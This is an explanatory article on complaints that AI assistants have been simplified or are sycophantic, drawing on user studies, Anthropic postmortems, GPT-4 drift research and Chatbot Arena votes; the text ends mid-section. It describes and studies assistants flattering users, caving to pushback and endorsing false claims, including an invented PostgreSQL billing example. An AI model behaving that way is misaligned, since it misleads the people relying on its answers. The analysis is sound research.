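# Why users and experts complain that AI assistants are simplified or too agreeable

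## What do people mean when they call an assistant simplified or sycophantic?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or coding agent that combines a large language model, which generates text a fragment at a time, with the instructions, settings and software that a provider adds. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such assistants to a mass public in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and others came after. Users complain that a company has "dumbed down" its assistant, and that the assistant flatters them or agrees with whatever they say. Researchers call the second problem sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or the quality of their work warrant. Simplification here means giving answers that are shorter, shallower or pitched lower than the user needs, whatever the cause.

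Reddit posts give some idea of how common complaints about AI assistants are. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI assistants. A language model, checked against human labels, classified 38% of the posts as negative and 20% as positive. Negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while posts about Anthropic became less negative. Much of this sentiment is about prices, outages and missing features rather than dumbing down or flattery. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) labelled 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum and found that 3.0% mentioned a recent decline in quality. That is a share of posts, not users, and it hides short bursts of complaints. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 27.2% of posts expressed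 frustration with a product version or complained about the removal of the older model GPT-4o or lost conversations.

### The complaints

People call an answer simplified when it gives a paragraph to a user who wanted a page, or explains to a database administrator what a database is. The same answer may suit a beginner, so whether it is a fault depends on the reader.

Complaints that an assistant has been simplified often include forgetfulness. After the GPT-5 release, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found sharp rises in posts about declining performance and inconsistent behaviour, with users describing broken writing and coding routines and lost continuity of memory. Dai and colleagues counted 370 posts about lost, deleted or missing conversations in that week. Losing a chat history makes the assistant seem less intelligent to someone who relied on it, though the loss isn't evidence about how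 well the model reasons. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorted Reddit discussion of seven chatbots by the risks listed in a US government framework and found that failures of validity and reliability came up most often.

Empty praise is hard to measure because praise is excessive only relative to the person receiving it. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a sum but irritates an engineer who has solved the same one. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score how much praise a reply contains, P, and estimate how much the situation warrants, W, which rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and the quality expected from that user. The excess is P − W, or zero if the reply praises less than warranted. They found that 15.1% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised the user, compared with 12.0% from Anthropic's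 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Subject mattered more than model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraising in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry. These figures depend on the judgement of the people who set W, though. Two experienced schoolteachers from outside the project agreed with each other only moderately about which replies went too far (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less well with the researchers (0.45).

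An assistant can agree with a user without praising her, or praise her while contradicting her. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts uncritical agreement by what the assistant agrees with. The assistant may endorse a bad inference (that one failed exam ruins a future) or reinforce an emotion (telling someone furious with a colleague that anyone would be just as angry). It may also confirm a false fact (that Sydney is the capital of Australia), which, unlike the other two, can be checked against a known correct answer.

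Caving under pressure takes at least two turns. The assistant gives a correct answer, the user objects without new evidence or argument, and the assistant abandons it. A user who notices this once has reason to doubt every later "you're right", including the justified ones.

Some users make the opposite complaint, that an assistant is cold, preachy or argumentative. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT urged them to take a breath and they only wanted information. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a model that does this less. Other users had already objected to new models that seemed colder than the ones they replaced, so one change of tone probably wouldn't satisfy both groups.

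A single reply can draw nearly all of these complaints. For example, a developer with ten years' experience mentions early in a conversation that she is building a billing system on PostgreSQL, a database program, and asks how to store prices. The assistant recommends a decimal column, because an ordinary floating-point column only approximates amounts such as 0.10, and the small errors can add up over many invoices. She says she is fairly sure that floating point stores 0.10 exactly, which is false. The assistant replies: "Great point, you clearly know your databases! You're right, floating point stores 0.10 exactly, so go with that. Think of a column as a labelled drawer in a filing cabinet. Here's how to set it up in MySQL."

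The opening is empty praise. The next sentence agrees with a false claim. The assistant has also caved, because it had the matter right a moment earlier and the user gave no argument against it. The filing cabinet comparison is simplification. MySQL is a different database program, so the assistant has lost track of what she told it. If it had curtly told her that she was wrong and should read the manual, she might have called it cold. These problems need separate fixes, since deleting the compliment would leave the error in place, and correcting the error would leave the filing cabinet comparison.

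There is some evidence that praise and agreement are also separate inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of open models on replies that did or did not show a given behaviour. This activity is a long list of numbers at each layer of processing, and subtracting one set's average from the other's gives a direction for the behaviour. Pushing a model's activity along the praise direction made it praise more but barely changed how often it agreed with false claims, and pushing along the false-agreement direction barely changed praise. In early layers, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction), but by layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. The main tests used sums and simple facts, which are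 very different from feedback on a novel, though the researchers report that the separation also held in freer, multi-turn conversations.

People reading a conversation also distinguish between different parts of sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 participants across three studies read exchanges between a person and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. The participants were judging someone else's conversation, and flattery may well read differently to the person receiving it. Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues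 (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that none of the sycophancy measures they reviewed assessed how people perceive the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also describes a problem with using a single score, which is that two models can get the same score by failing in different ways, and a fix that works on one may not help the other.

### How developers build an assistant

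Any of these complaints can start in several places, because an assistant has several layers.

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document, whether with a popular misconception or with what an expert would write. But it has no settled way of answering questions, and may respond to one with three more, as if continuing a list on a web page. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good conversations, from which it learns a default length, level and tone. If those examples favour short, friendly explanations, specialists may find the resulting assistant shallow.

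In the common version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Because nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers an answer scoring a to an answer scoring b is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. This training rewards the kinds of answers raters tended to choose, as estimated by the reward model. Those answers overlap heavily with the true and useful ones, but if raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, the assistant can learn to favour agreement too.

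All of this goes into the model itself, which stays fixed until the provider trains or installs another. Separately, the provider gives the model a system prompt before the user's first message, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, refusals and length. The provider can rewrite this prompt for every user at once in an afternoon, and a line asking for brief answers may be enough to make the same model seem less capable.

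The harness is the software around the model, including the system prompt, memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, caching (reusing earlier computation to save time and money) and settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once, the software has to cut or summarise something, and the assistant loses the beginning of the conversation. Coding agents depend heavily on the harness. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, drew complaints of its own in 2026.

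A short answer may come from the training examples, a line in the system prompt or a reasoning setting. The user sees only the reply and can't tell from it which one was the cause.

### What Reddit users notice, and how they explain it

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people in that position cope. They searched the r/ChatGPT forum for 73 keywords and gathered 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, by about 54,000 users, from July to December 2025. They read posts and comments closely, sorted them into themes, and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

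Many users detect sycophancy by its phrasing, such as "Beautiful" or "Excellent" at the start of every reply and an offer of further help at the end. Others test the assistant on material whose quality they already know. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately gave it weak business logic and reported that it supported every suggestion. Some users give the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or compare different ChatGPT releases. Others reword a question to see whether the answer changes to match the wording.

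These methods vary in quality. Planting a bad idea is a fair test because the user knows beforehand what a candid answer would look like. Comparing two assistants shows that they differ but not which is right, since the harsher one may be no more accurate. Rewording a question is unreliable because it easily changes what is being asked. One user reported that asking whether bananas are an allergen, after feeling unwell, produced an alarming answer, while asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas produced a balanced one, but someone who mentions feeling unwell should get a different answer.

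Users' memories of past releases are even weaker evidence. Another user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as fawning. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering. The user may have meant an earlier version from the same month, but either way, the recollection could not settle whether the model had changed.

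Users disagree about the cause. Some blame training, saying that human raters reward answers that affirm them or that the training text is itself full of people-pleasing. Only about 0.05% of the discussion explicitly mentioned RLHF. Others see a business decision to keep people engaged and subscribed. One of them cited what they believed was a former GPT-4o system prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Still others hold users responsible, because the assistant mirrors their wording and their desire for affirmation. These theories are more compatible than their holders seem to think. A company that trains on what people choose has made a business decision and carried it out through training, using its customers' tastes. Nobody outside the company can easily determine how much each factor is to blame, since the rating data and the reward model are not public.

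Noshin and colleagues put negative sentiment at about 9.5% of discussions and positive sentiment at about 10%. Some of the people who welcomed the behaviour were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and they described the assistant's affirmation as real support. The study is useful for learning what people notice and suspect, but it is close to worthless as a poll, so the two percentages don't show that people are evenly split between hating flattery and liking it. The researchers chose their keywords from academic papers by similarity to the word "sycophancy", and the list includes "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would turn up posts about almost anything. They measured sentiment with a dictionary of emotional words, and a furious complaint that quotes the assistant's "brilliant" and "beautiful" contains plenty of positive ones. The data come from one forum about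 one product, with users who are younger, more Western and more technical than the public. The researchers themselves call the counts estimates and not true prevalence.

### Five accounts

The explanations that users and researchers offer reduce to five, and they can hold together.

According to the capability account, the assistant really does perform worse, because something in the product changed or failed. The change may be in the model, the system prompt or the rest of the harness.

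According to the rising-standards account, the assistant hasn't changed, but its users now expect more and judge it more harshly. This is hard to test because, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, a declining product and rising standards would lead to the same complaints.

According to the mismatch account, the problem is that the provider sets a single default for a broad public, and that default suits some users badly, often experts. The assistant need not have got worse, since the filing cabinet answer would have served that developer poorly even on the day the product launched.

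According to the honesty account, users object because the assistant tells them what pleases them instead of giving its best assessment. Even deserved praise then loses its value, because users cannot tell it from undeserved praise.

According to the status account, users complain because an answer implies that they rank low, or because complaining lets them show their discernment. An expert may resent an explanation written for beginners even if it is entirely correct, and may enjoy telling others that it was beneath her.

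The causes of an assistant's behaviour are different from people's reasons for minding it. Training, prompts and software could explain why the assistant praised the developer. The praise may have annoyed her because it was untrue or patronising, or because she had read the same sentence forty times that week. Even if RLHF were the whole cause of the praise, it wouldn't explain her annoyance.

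## Has the assistant really got worse?

It is plausible that an assistant has become less capable, because a provider can change almost any part of it without changing its name. Someone who uses Claude in March and again in April may get the same model with different settings, or the same model and settings on a faulty server. People who give an assistant similar work every day may notice a change before the provider does, because the provider's tests cover only the situations someone thought to include.

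An assistant can get worse in at least seven ways while keeping the same name. The provider can install new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It can also have the model reason for less time before answering, send some requests to a smaller, cheaper model, or compress the weights by storing each number less precisely to save memory. A line in the system prompt can limit the length of answers. The software can lose part of the conversation, and a server bug can garble the output of a model that otherwise works.

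There are documented cases of new weights (such as the withdrawn GPT-4o update), reduced reasoning, lost context, length limits and server bugs. Covert compression and covert routing to a smaller model are so far only suspicions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* comes closest to evidence of routing. It reports that Reddit users found Claude Code passing parts of its work to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, more often than they expected. This is visible only in the detailed logs, but handing over a subtask is different from secretly replacing the model a customer chose.

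### Claude Code in spring 2026

Much of what outsiders know about this kind of decline comes from Claude Code. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of Claude Code logs on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to VentureBeat, the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading or editing a file. Laurenzo found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but now tended to start editing straight away. It also stopped early more often and settled for the simplest fix. Other heavy users had similar complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found that Claude ignored instructions and repeated mistakes even at its maximum effort setting.

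Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disputed her main conclusion. He said the February update that she took as a sign of shallower reasoning had only hidden the reasoning from the screen. He acknowledged two other changes. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, had itself set how much to reason about each task. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium because users complained that Claude consumed too many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter use). He pointed out that Anthropic had announced the lower setting in the changelog and a pop-up, and that users could raise it again. He replied "This is false" to the charge that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code.

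Many users took all this to mean that nothing was wrong. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some felt "gaslit" when the company published a much fuller explanation on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, were not affected.

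The first change was to reasoning effort, the setting for roughly how much working the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, and some users then found Claude thinking for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The change could help explain the hasty editing in Laurenzo's logs, since an agent that reasons less may well read less before it acts. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff. VentureBeat notes that the changelog for that day lists only business and API customers, so individual subscribers may have waited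 longer.

The second fault was a bug that began on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with each request, including Claude's earlier reasoning, and the servers cache it until the user has been inactive for a while. Anthropic therefore decided that the program would drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the restart quicker and cheaper. The bug made the program drop the reasoning at every later turn as well. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it forgot decisions, repeated itself and used odd tools. The constant deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. This fault fits Papailiopoulos's complaint better than the effort setting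 does, since he had already turned effort up.

An unrelated change to the display of reasoning had helped hide the bug from Anthropic's testers, and the company described long-idle sessions as a corner case. But the developer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he wrote about the episode, and he estimated that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones. He concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" (Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

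The last change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April. Of the three faults, this one comes closest to literal simplification, because Anthropic had told Claude to shorten its answers and it did. But the line was in force for only four days, and most of the complaints came before it, so it can't explain those. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user claimed length instructions remained in the prompt after the reversal.

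The three changes also don't account for everything in Laurenzo's analysis, because she dated the start of the decline to February, before any of them. The switch to letting Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason might be responsible for that early decline. Cherny may also be right that hiding the reasoning distorted her estimates of its depth, but that would not change how many files Claude read before it edited one.

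Users had some reason to wonder whether the decline was deliberate. On the day the caching bug went live, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours, citing growing demand. After the postmortem, it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The company wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models," and no public evidence shows that it secretly swapped or weakened one. But Anthropic did choose the lower effort setting, knowing that it would slightly reduce the model's intelligence, and it also chose the length limit. Both changes reduce the computing that a request needs. The company says that it wanted to cut delays and verbosity. Outsiders can't check this, because reasoning less makes an assistant both faster and cheaper to run.

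### Server bugs in 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account seven months earlier. After users reported in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, though these servers still ran Sonnet 4 and not a smaller model. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers. Another bug occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The third bug affected how the software chose the next token from the candidates the model had rated most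 likely. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find those candidates, and under some conditions a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) made this method drop the most likely one. Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers to some requests over 56.5 hours, according to a notice that Willison reproduced.

The misrouting also explains how users who insisted that Claude was broken and users who insisted that it was fine could both have been right. About 30% of Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. The other users saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. As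 in 2026, the company denied reducing quality to cope with demand.

### GPT-4 in 2023

People were arguing about whether assistants had got worse before either incident, and the best-known argument was over what counts as worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested how well OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify primes among 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would score. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so, averaging 638 characters per response, while the June version usually gave only an answer, averaging about four characters, and called nearly every number composite. But the older and weaker GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%, and GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts.

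The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this made the result meaningless. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can do the arithmetic. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. They distinguished a model's capability, which it mostly acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which providers often adjust through fine-tuning. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. A coding test in the original paper had a similar flaw. The June version added text around its code, and the test failed any answer that wouldn't run exactly as written, without checking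 whether the code was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the first test, but the larger one makes it hard to accept their claim that all the versions were equally bad. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on a set that is half composites, and the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains why the two tests gave different results. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and nearly all random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot. The March version could apparently recognize the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones, while the June version guessed on all of them.

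Whether this was a loss of capability matters a lot to researchers but much less to users. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it is little comfort to hear that an ability still exists but now needs a different prompt. The same is true of Claude Code in 2026, when the model's weights were intact. The capability account requires only that the assistant does worse in use, which leaves open what it does worse at. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

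### Decline within a single conversation

An assistant can also get worse during a single conversation, even if the provider changes nothing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this with 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock. Every turn had an exact answer, and the questions stayed equally difficult, so harder questions could not explain a falling score. When the models received the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When they received a short, correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the full conversation.

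A second experiment separated the effect of the assistant's messages from that of the user's. Şenol took 48 maths problems, revealed each one a piece at a time, and either kept the model's earlier replies in the conversation or left them out. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. A model that makes an early mistake may keep building on it. Users get little warning, because answers in the longer dialogues remained far more coherent than accurate.

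These were small or fairly old models, and the summaries came from a program that always knew the right answer. Real users have no such program, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current assistants. But if current assistants also show some drop, it offers a mundane explanation for some complaints. Someone who tried an assistant with short questions in January and was running day-long projects on it by March would see worse results even if the assistant hadn't changed. Starting a new conversation with a careful summary is an easy way to check whether this is the cause.

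### How to detect a real decline

Suppose that an assistant completes 80% of a certain kind of task, and 77% after an update. How many prompts would it take to see this? By convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should catch a real fall 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

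Here d is the size of the fall, 0.03, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. V measures the random variation in the comparison. If each version gets its own random prompts, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337, and n is about 2,900 prompts per version.

Running the same prompts on both versions greatly reduces the number needed. Both versions get the easy prompts right and the hard ones wrong, so the comparison no longer depends on which version drew the harder set. Suppose 93% of prompts give the same result both times, 5% go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. The fall is still three points, but the variance V is now only about 0.07, and n, the number of prompts needed, drops to about 610.

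The analysis then ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. Out of 610 prompts, about 31 would get worse answers and 12 would get better ones. If the update had made no difference, each of those 43 changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and 31 or more would be for the worse only about three times in a thousand. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for language models. Its version checks only for declines and would need about 480 prompts here.

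They also measured how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed. They ran the same open model twice on the same questions with its deliberate randomness switched off, and 1.3% of the answers still flipped between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% did. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in rounding can lead a model to choose a different word, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed.

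The same tests measured the effect of compressing a model's weights. Storing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits each instead of 16 lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 40.7%, a clear loss over about 25,000 questions. Most of the 8-bit versions of that model showed no clear loss. A larger 4-bit model fell much further, from 57% to 18%, but Kübler and colleagues attributed that mainly to a bug in the serving software. Outsiders could therefore probably detect it if a provider secretly used heavy compression, but only if they had saved results on a large set of questions from before the change.

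A user's bad week is only weak evidence that an assistant has got slightly worse. Someone who runs 20 tasks in a week on an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time should expect four failures, but about 9% of such users will see seven or more by chance alone. If the success rate drops to 77%, that share rises to about 16%. Among 100,000 people using an unchanged assistant, nearly 9,000 would have a week with seven or more failures, and they are the people most likely to post about it.

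Published scores can mislead in the same way. On 12 April 2026 the operators of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and many people took this as proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" it. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30, VentureBeat reports. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one fabricated answer. When the scores were announced, Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug and had not yet added the length limit. Nolan cites other figures as signs of the decline, including a security firm's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so the finding shows little about what went wrong in the spring.

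Regular testing of the same models would help, and Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) built *GardenBench* for that purpose. It gives most of its models about 100 small tasks every day, such as identifying birds and solving ciphers, for less than $50 a run. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores moved enough from day to day to change the rankings, but no model steadily rose or fell. In an earlier trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on 26–27 July, two days before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. This is at best weak evidence that the model got worse, because if seven answers in a hundred flip at random between two runs, the score will typically move by two or three points. Dozens of daily runs before and after a change would make the comparison much stronger.

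GardenBench would also have missed all three 2026 faults, because it sends short, fresh prompts through the API. The faults were in Claude Code, and one appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for an hour. Heavy users encountered those conditions in their normal use.

Users could be right even though each of them had little evidence. Suppose a bug affects one session in twenty and cuts the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 20%. The average over all sessions falls only from 80% to 77%, and the provider needs hundreds or thousands of prompts to detect the drop. But a user whose work always triggers the bug has about a 74% chance of failing in at least four of five sessions, compared with less than 1% on a healthy assistant. One such user could still be unlucky. When many users independently describe the same odd symptom, such as an assistant that forgets why it made an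 edit, bad luck becomes a poor explanation, and engineers have something specific to look for. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults.

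## Are users' standards rising instead?

Claude Code did get worse in the spring of 2026. But rising standards may also make people less satisfied with an assistant that hasn't changed, because each better one they try raises their expectations. Someone who was amazed in early 2023 that a chatbot could write a passable cover letter may find the same letter generic a year later. She remembers being amazed but forgets how little she expected back then, so she concludes that the company has dumbed the assistant down.

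### Expectation and adaptation

Researchers studied this kind of disappointment long before chatbots. Expectation-confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in papers from 1977 and 1980, holds that customers' satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what they expected. The same meal can disappoint a diner who has read a rave review and please another who has read a bad one. Falling short of expectations lowers satisfaction more than exceeding them raises it.

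Harry Helson proposed in his 1964 adaptation-level theory that people judge a thing against a standard formed from their experiences of similar things. A suitcase feels light to someone who has spent the morning lifting heavier ones. When experiences improve, the standard rises and the same thing seems worse. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the result a hedonic treadmill, because satisfaction drifts back towards where it was after each improvement.

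*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* draws on both theories, which lead to somewhat different predictions. Researchers who apply expectation-confirmation theory to software usually study the expectations people form by using one product. In adaptation-level theory, people judge a product against a standard that comes from the whole category. A person who uses Gemini at work could therefore grow dissatisfied with an unchanged ChatGPT at home, and someone who has already used other assistants could be hard to please on her first day with a new one.

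### Blind votes on frozen models

A fair test of this account needs people to judge an unchanged model repeatedly over many months, without knowing which model it is. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, happened to provide such a test. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

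*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 of these votes, from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of frozen models. Some were dated snapshots, such as the GPT-4 version that OpenAI labelled 0314, and others had openly published weights, such as Llama 2. They excluded names like "gemini-pro", which can refer to different models from month to month. They then looked at how verdicts changed over time within each of 2,231 pairs.

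On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". Within the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that was on the site for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping periods. A simpler comparison uses the 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every one of these pairs, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The pairs include GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, which were among the best models available in 2023.

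The site as a whole looked much like Brickman and Campbell's treadmill. Based on the site's votes, a typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### A threshold for acceptable answers

The researchers describe a verdict with a simple model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" when

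max(q_a, q_b) < r

which means that even the better answer falls short. Otherwise she picks the better one. Suppose she makes three comparisons, in which the better answers score 45, 60 and 80, and her threshold rises from 40 to 50 to 65.

| Threshold r | Better answer scores 45 | Better answer scores 60 | Better answer scores 80 | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | accepted | accepted | accepted | 0 |
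| 50 | both bad | accepted | accepted | 1 |
| 65 | both bad | both bad | accepted | 2 |

The better answer in each comparison stays the better one throughout. She has only become harder to satisfy.

She could also have become harder to satisfy without raising her threshold. Suppose r stays at 40, but she reads more closely and notices more flaws, so she rates every answer 10 points lower. The better answers now score 35, 50 and 70, and she rejects one comparison, as she would if r had risen to 50. If she instead rates every answer 25 points lower, she rejects two. The votes depend only on the gap between quality and threshold, so they can't show whether a user wants more or has learned to spot mistakes. It would be unfair to call someone picky because she has learned that a confident citation may be invented, since that has made her a better judge.

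In 2024, voters could tell the better answer from the worse one as well as before, even as the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The researchers measured this by how often the stronger model won, meaning the one with the better record across all its matches. It won 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner, and that share didn't change during 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a margin of about two points either way over the whole period). If voters had merely become careless, it would have fallen.

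The threshold model alone doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose the stronger model wrote the better answers scoring 45 and 80 in the table, and the weaker model wrote the one scoring 60. As the threshold rose, the stronger model's share of the accepted answers would go from two thirds to a half and then to all of them, just because some comparisons dropped out. The flat share in 2024 suggests that the comparisons voters stopped deciding were much like the ones they kept deciding. The share was less steady in 2023, falling as far as 9.4 points below its May level before settling four to six points below it from December. Those months had few votes and few models, so the fall may mean little, but the evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024.

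### Are the same people becoming harsher?

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts buy it first and like it more than later customers do. If a similar change in who votes were all that happened on Arena, each voter's own verdicts would have stayed the same.

Returning voters became harsher. Among 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Comparing the same voter's verdicts on the same pair at least a month apart gave a rise of 2.30 points a month, but only 11,642 votes qualified and that estimate is much less precise. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Their first verdict on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they first voted. They had no earlier votes on the site, so they probably picked up their standard elsewhere,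 as adaptation-level theory predicts. They may also have been different kinds of people from earlier newcomers.

The effect doesn't seem to come from contrast with the model a voter has just seen. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in the next comparison, and the site, not the voters, chose which models they saw. If standards did rise, they rose through long experience, as they would if people judge models against everything they have seen.

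Arena identified voters by their network address, so "the same voter" may not always be the same person. Colleagues in one office may share an address, and one person may vote from home and from a phone under two different ones. Some of the apparent change within voters could therefore be a change in who was using the connection. A regular voter on a new connection would also look like a newcomer.

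### Did the models or the website change?

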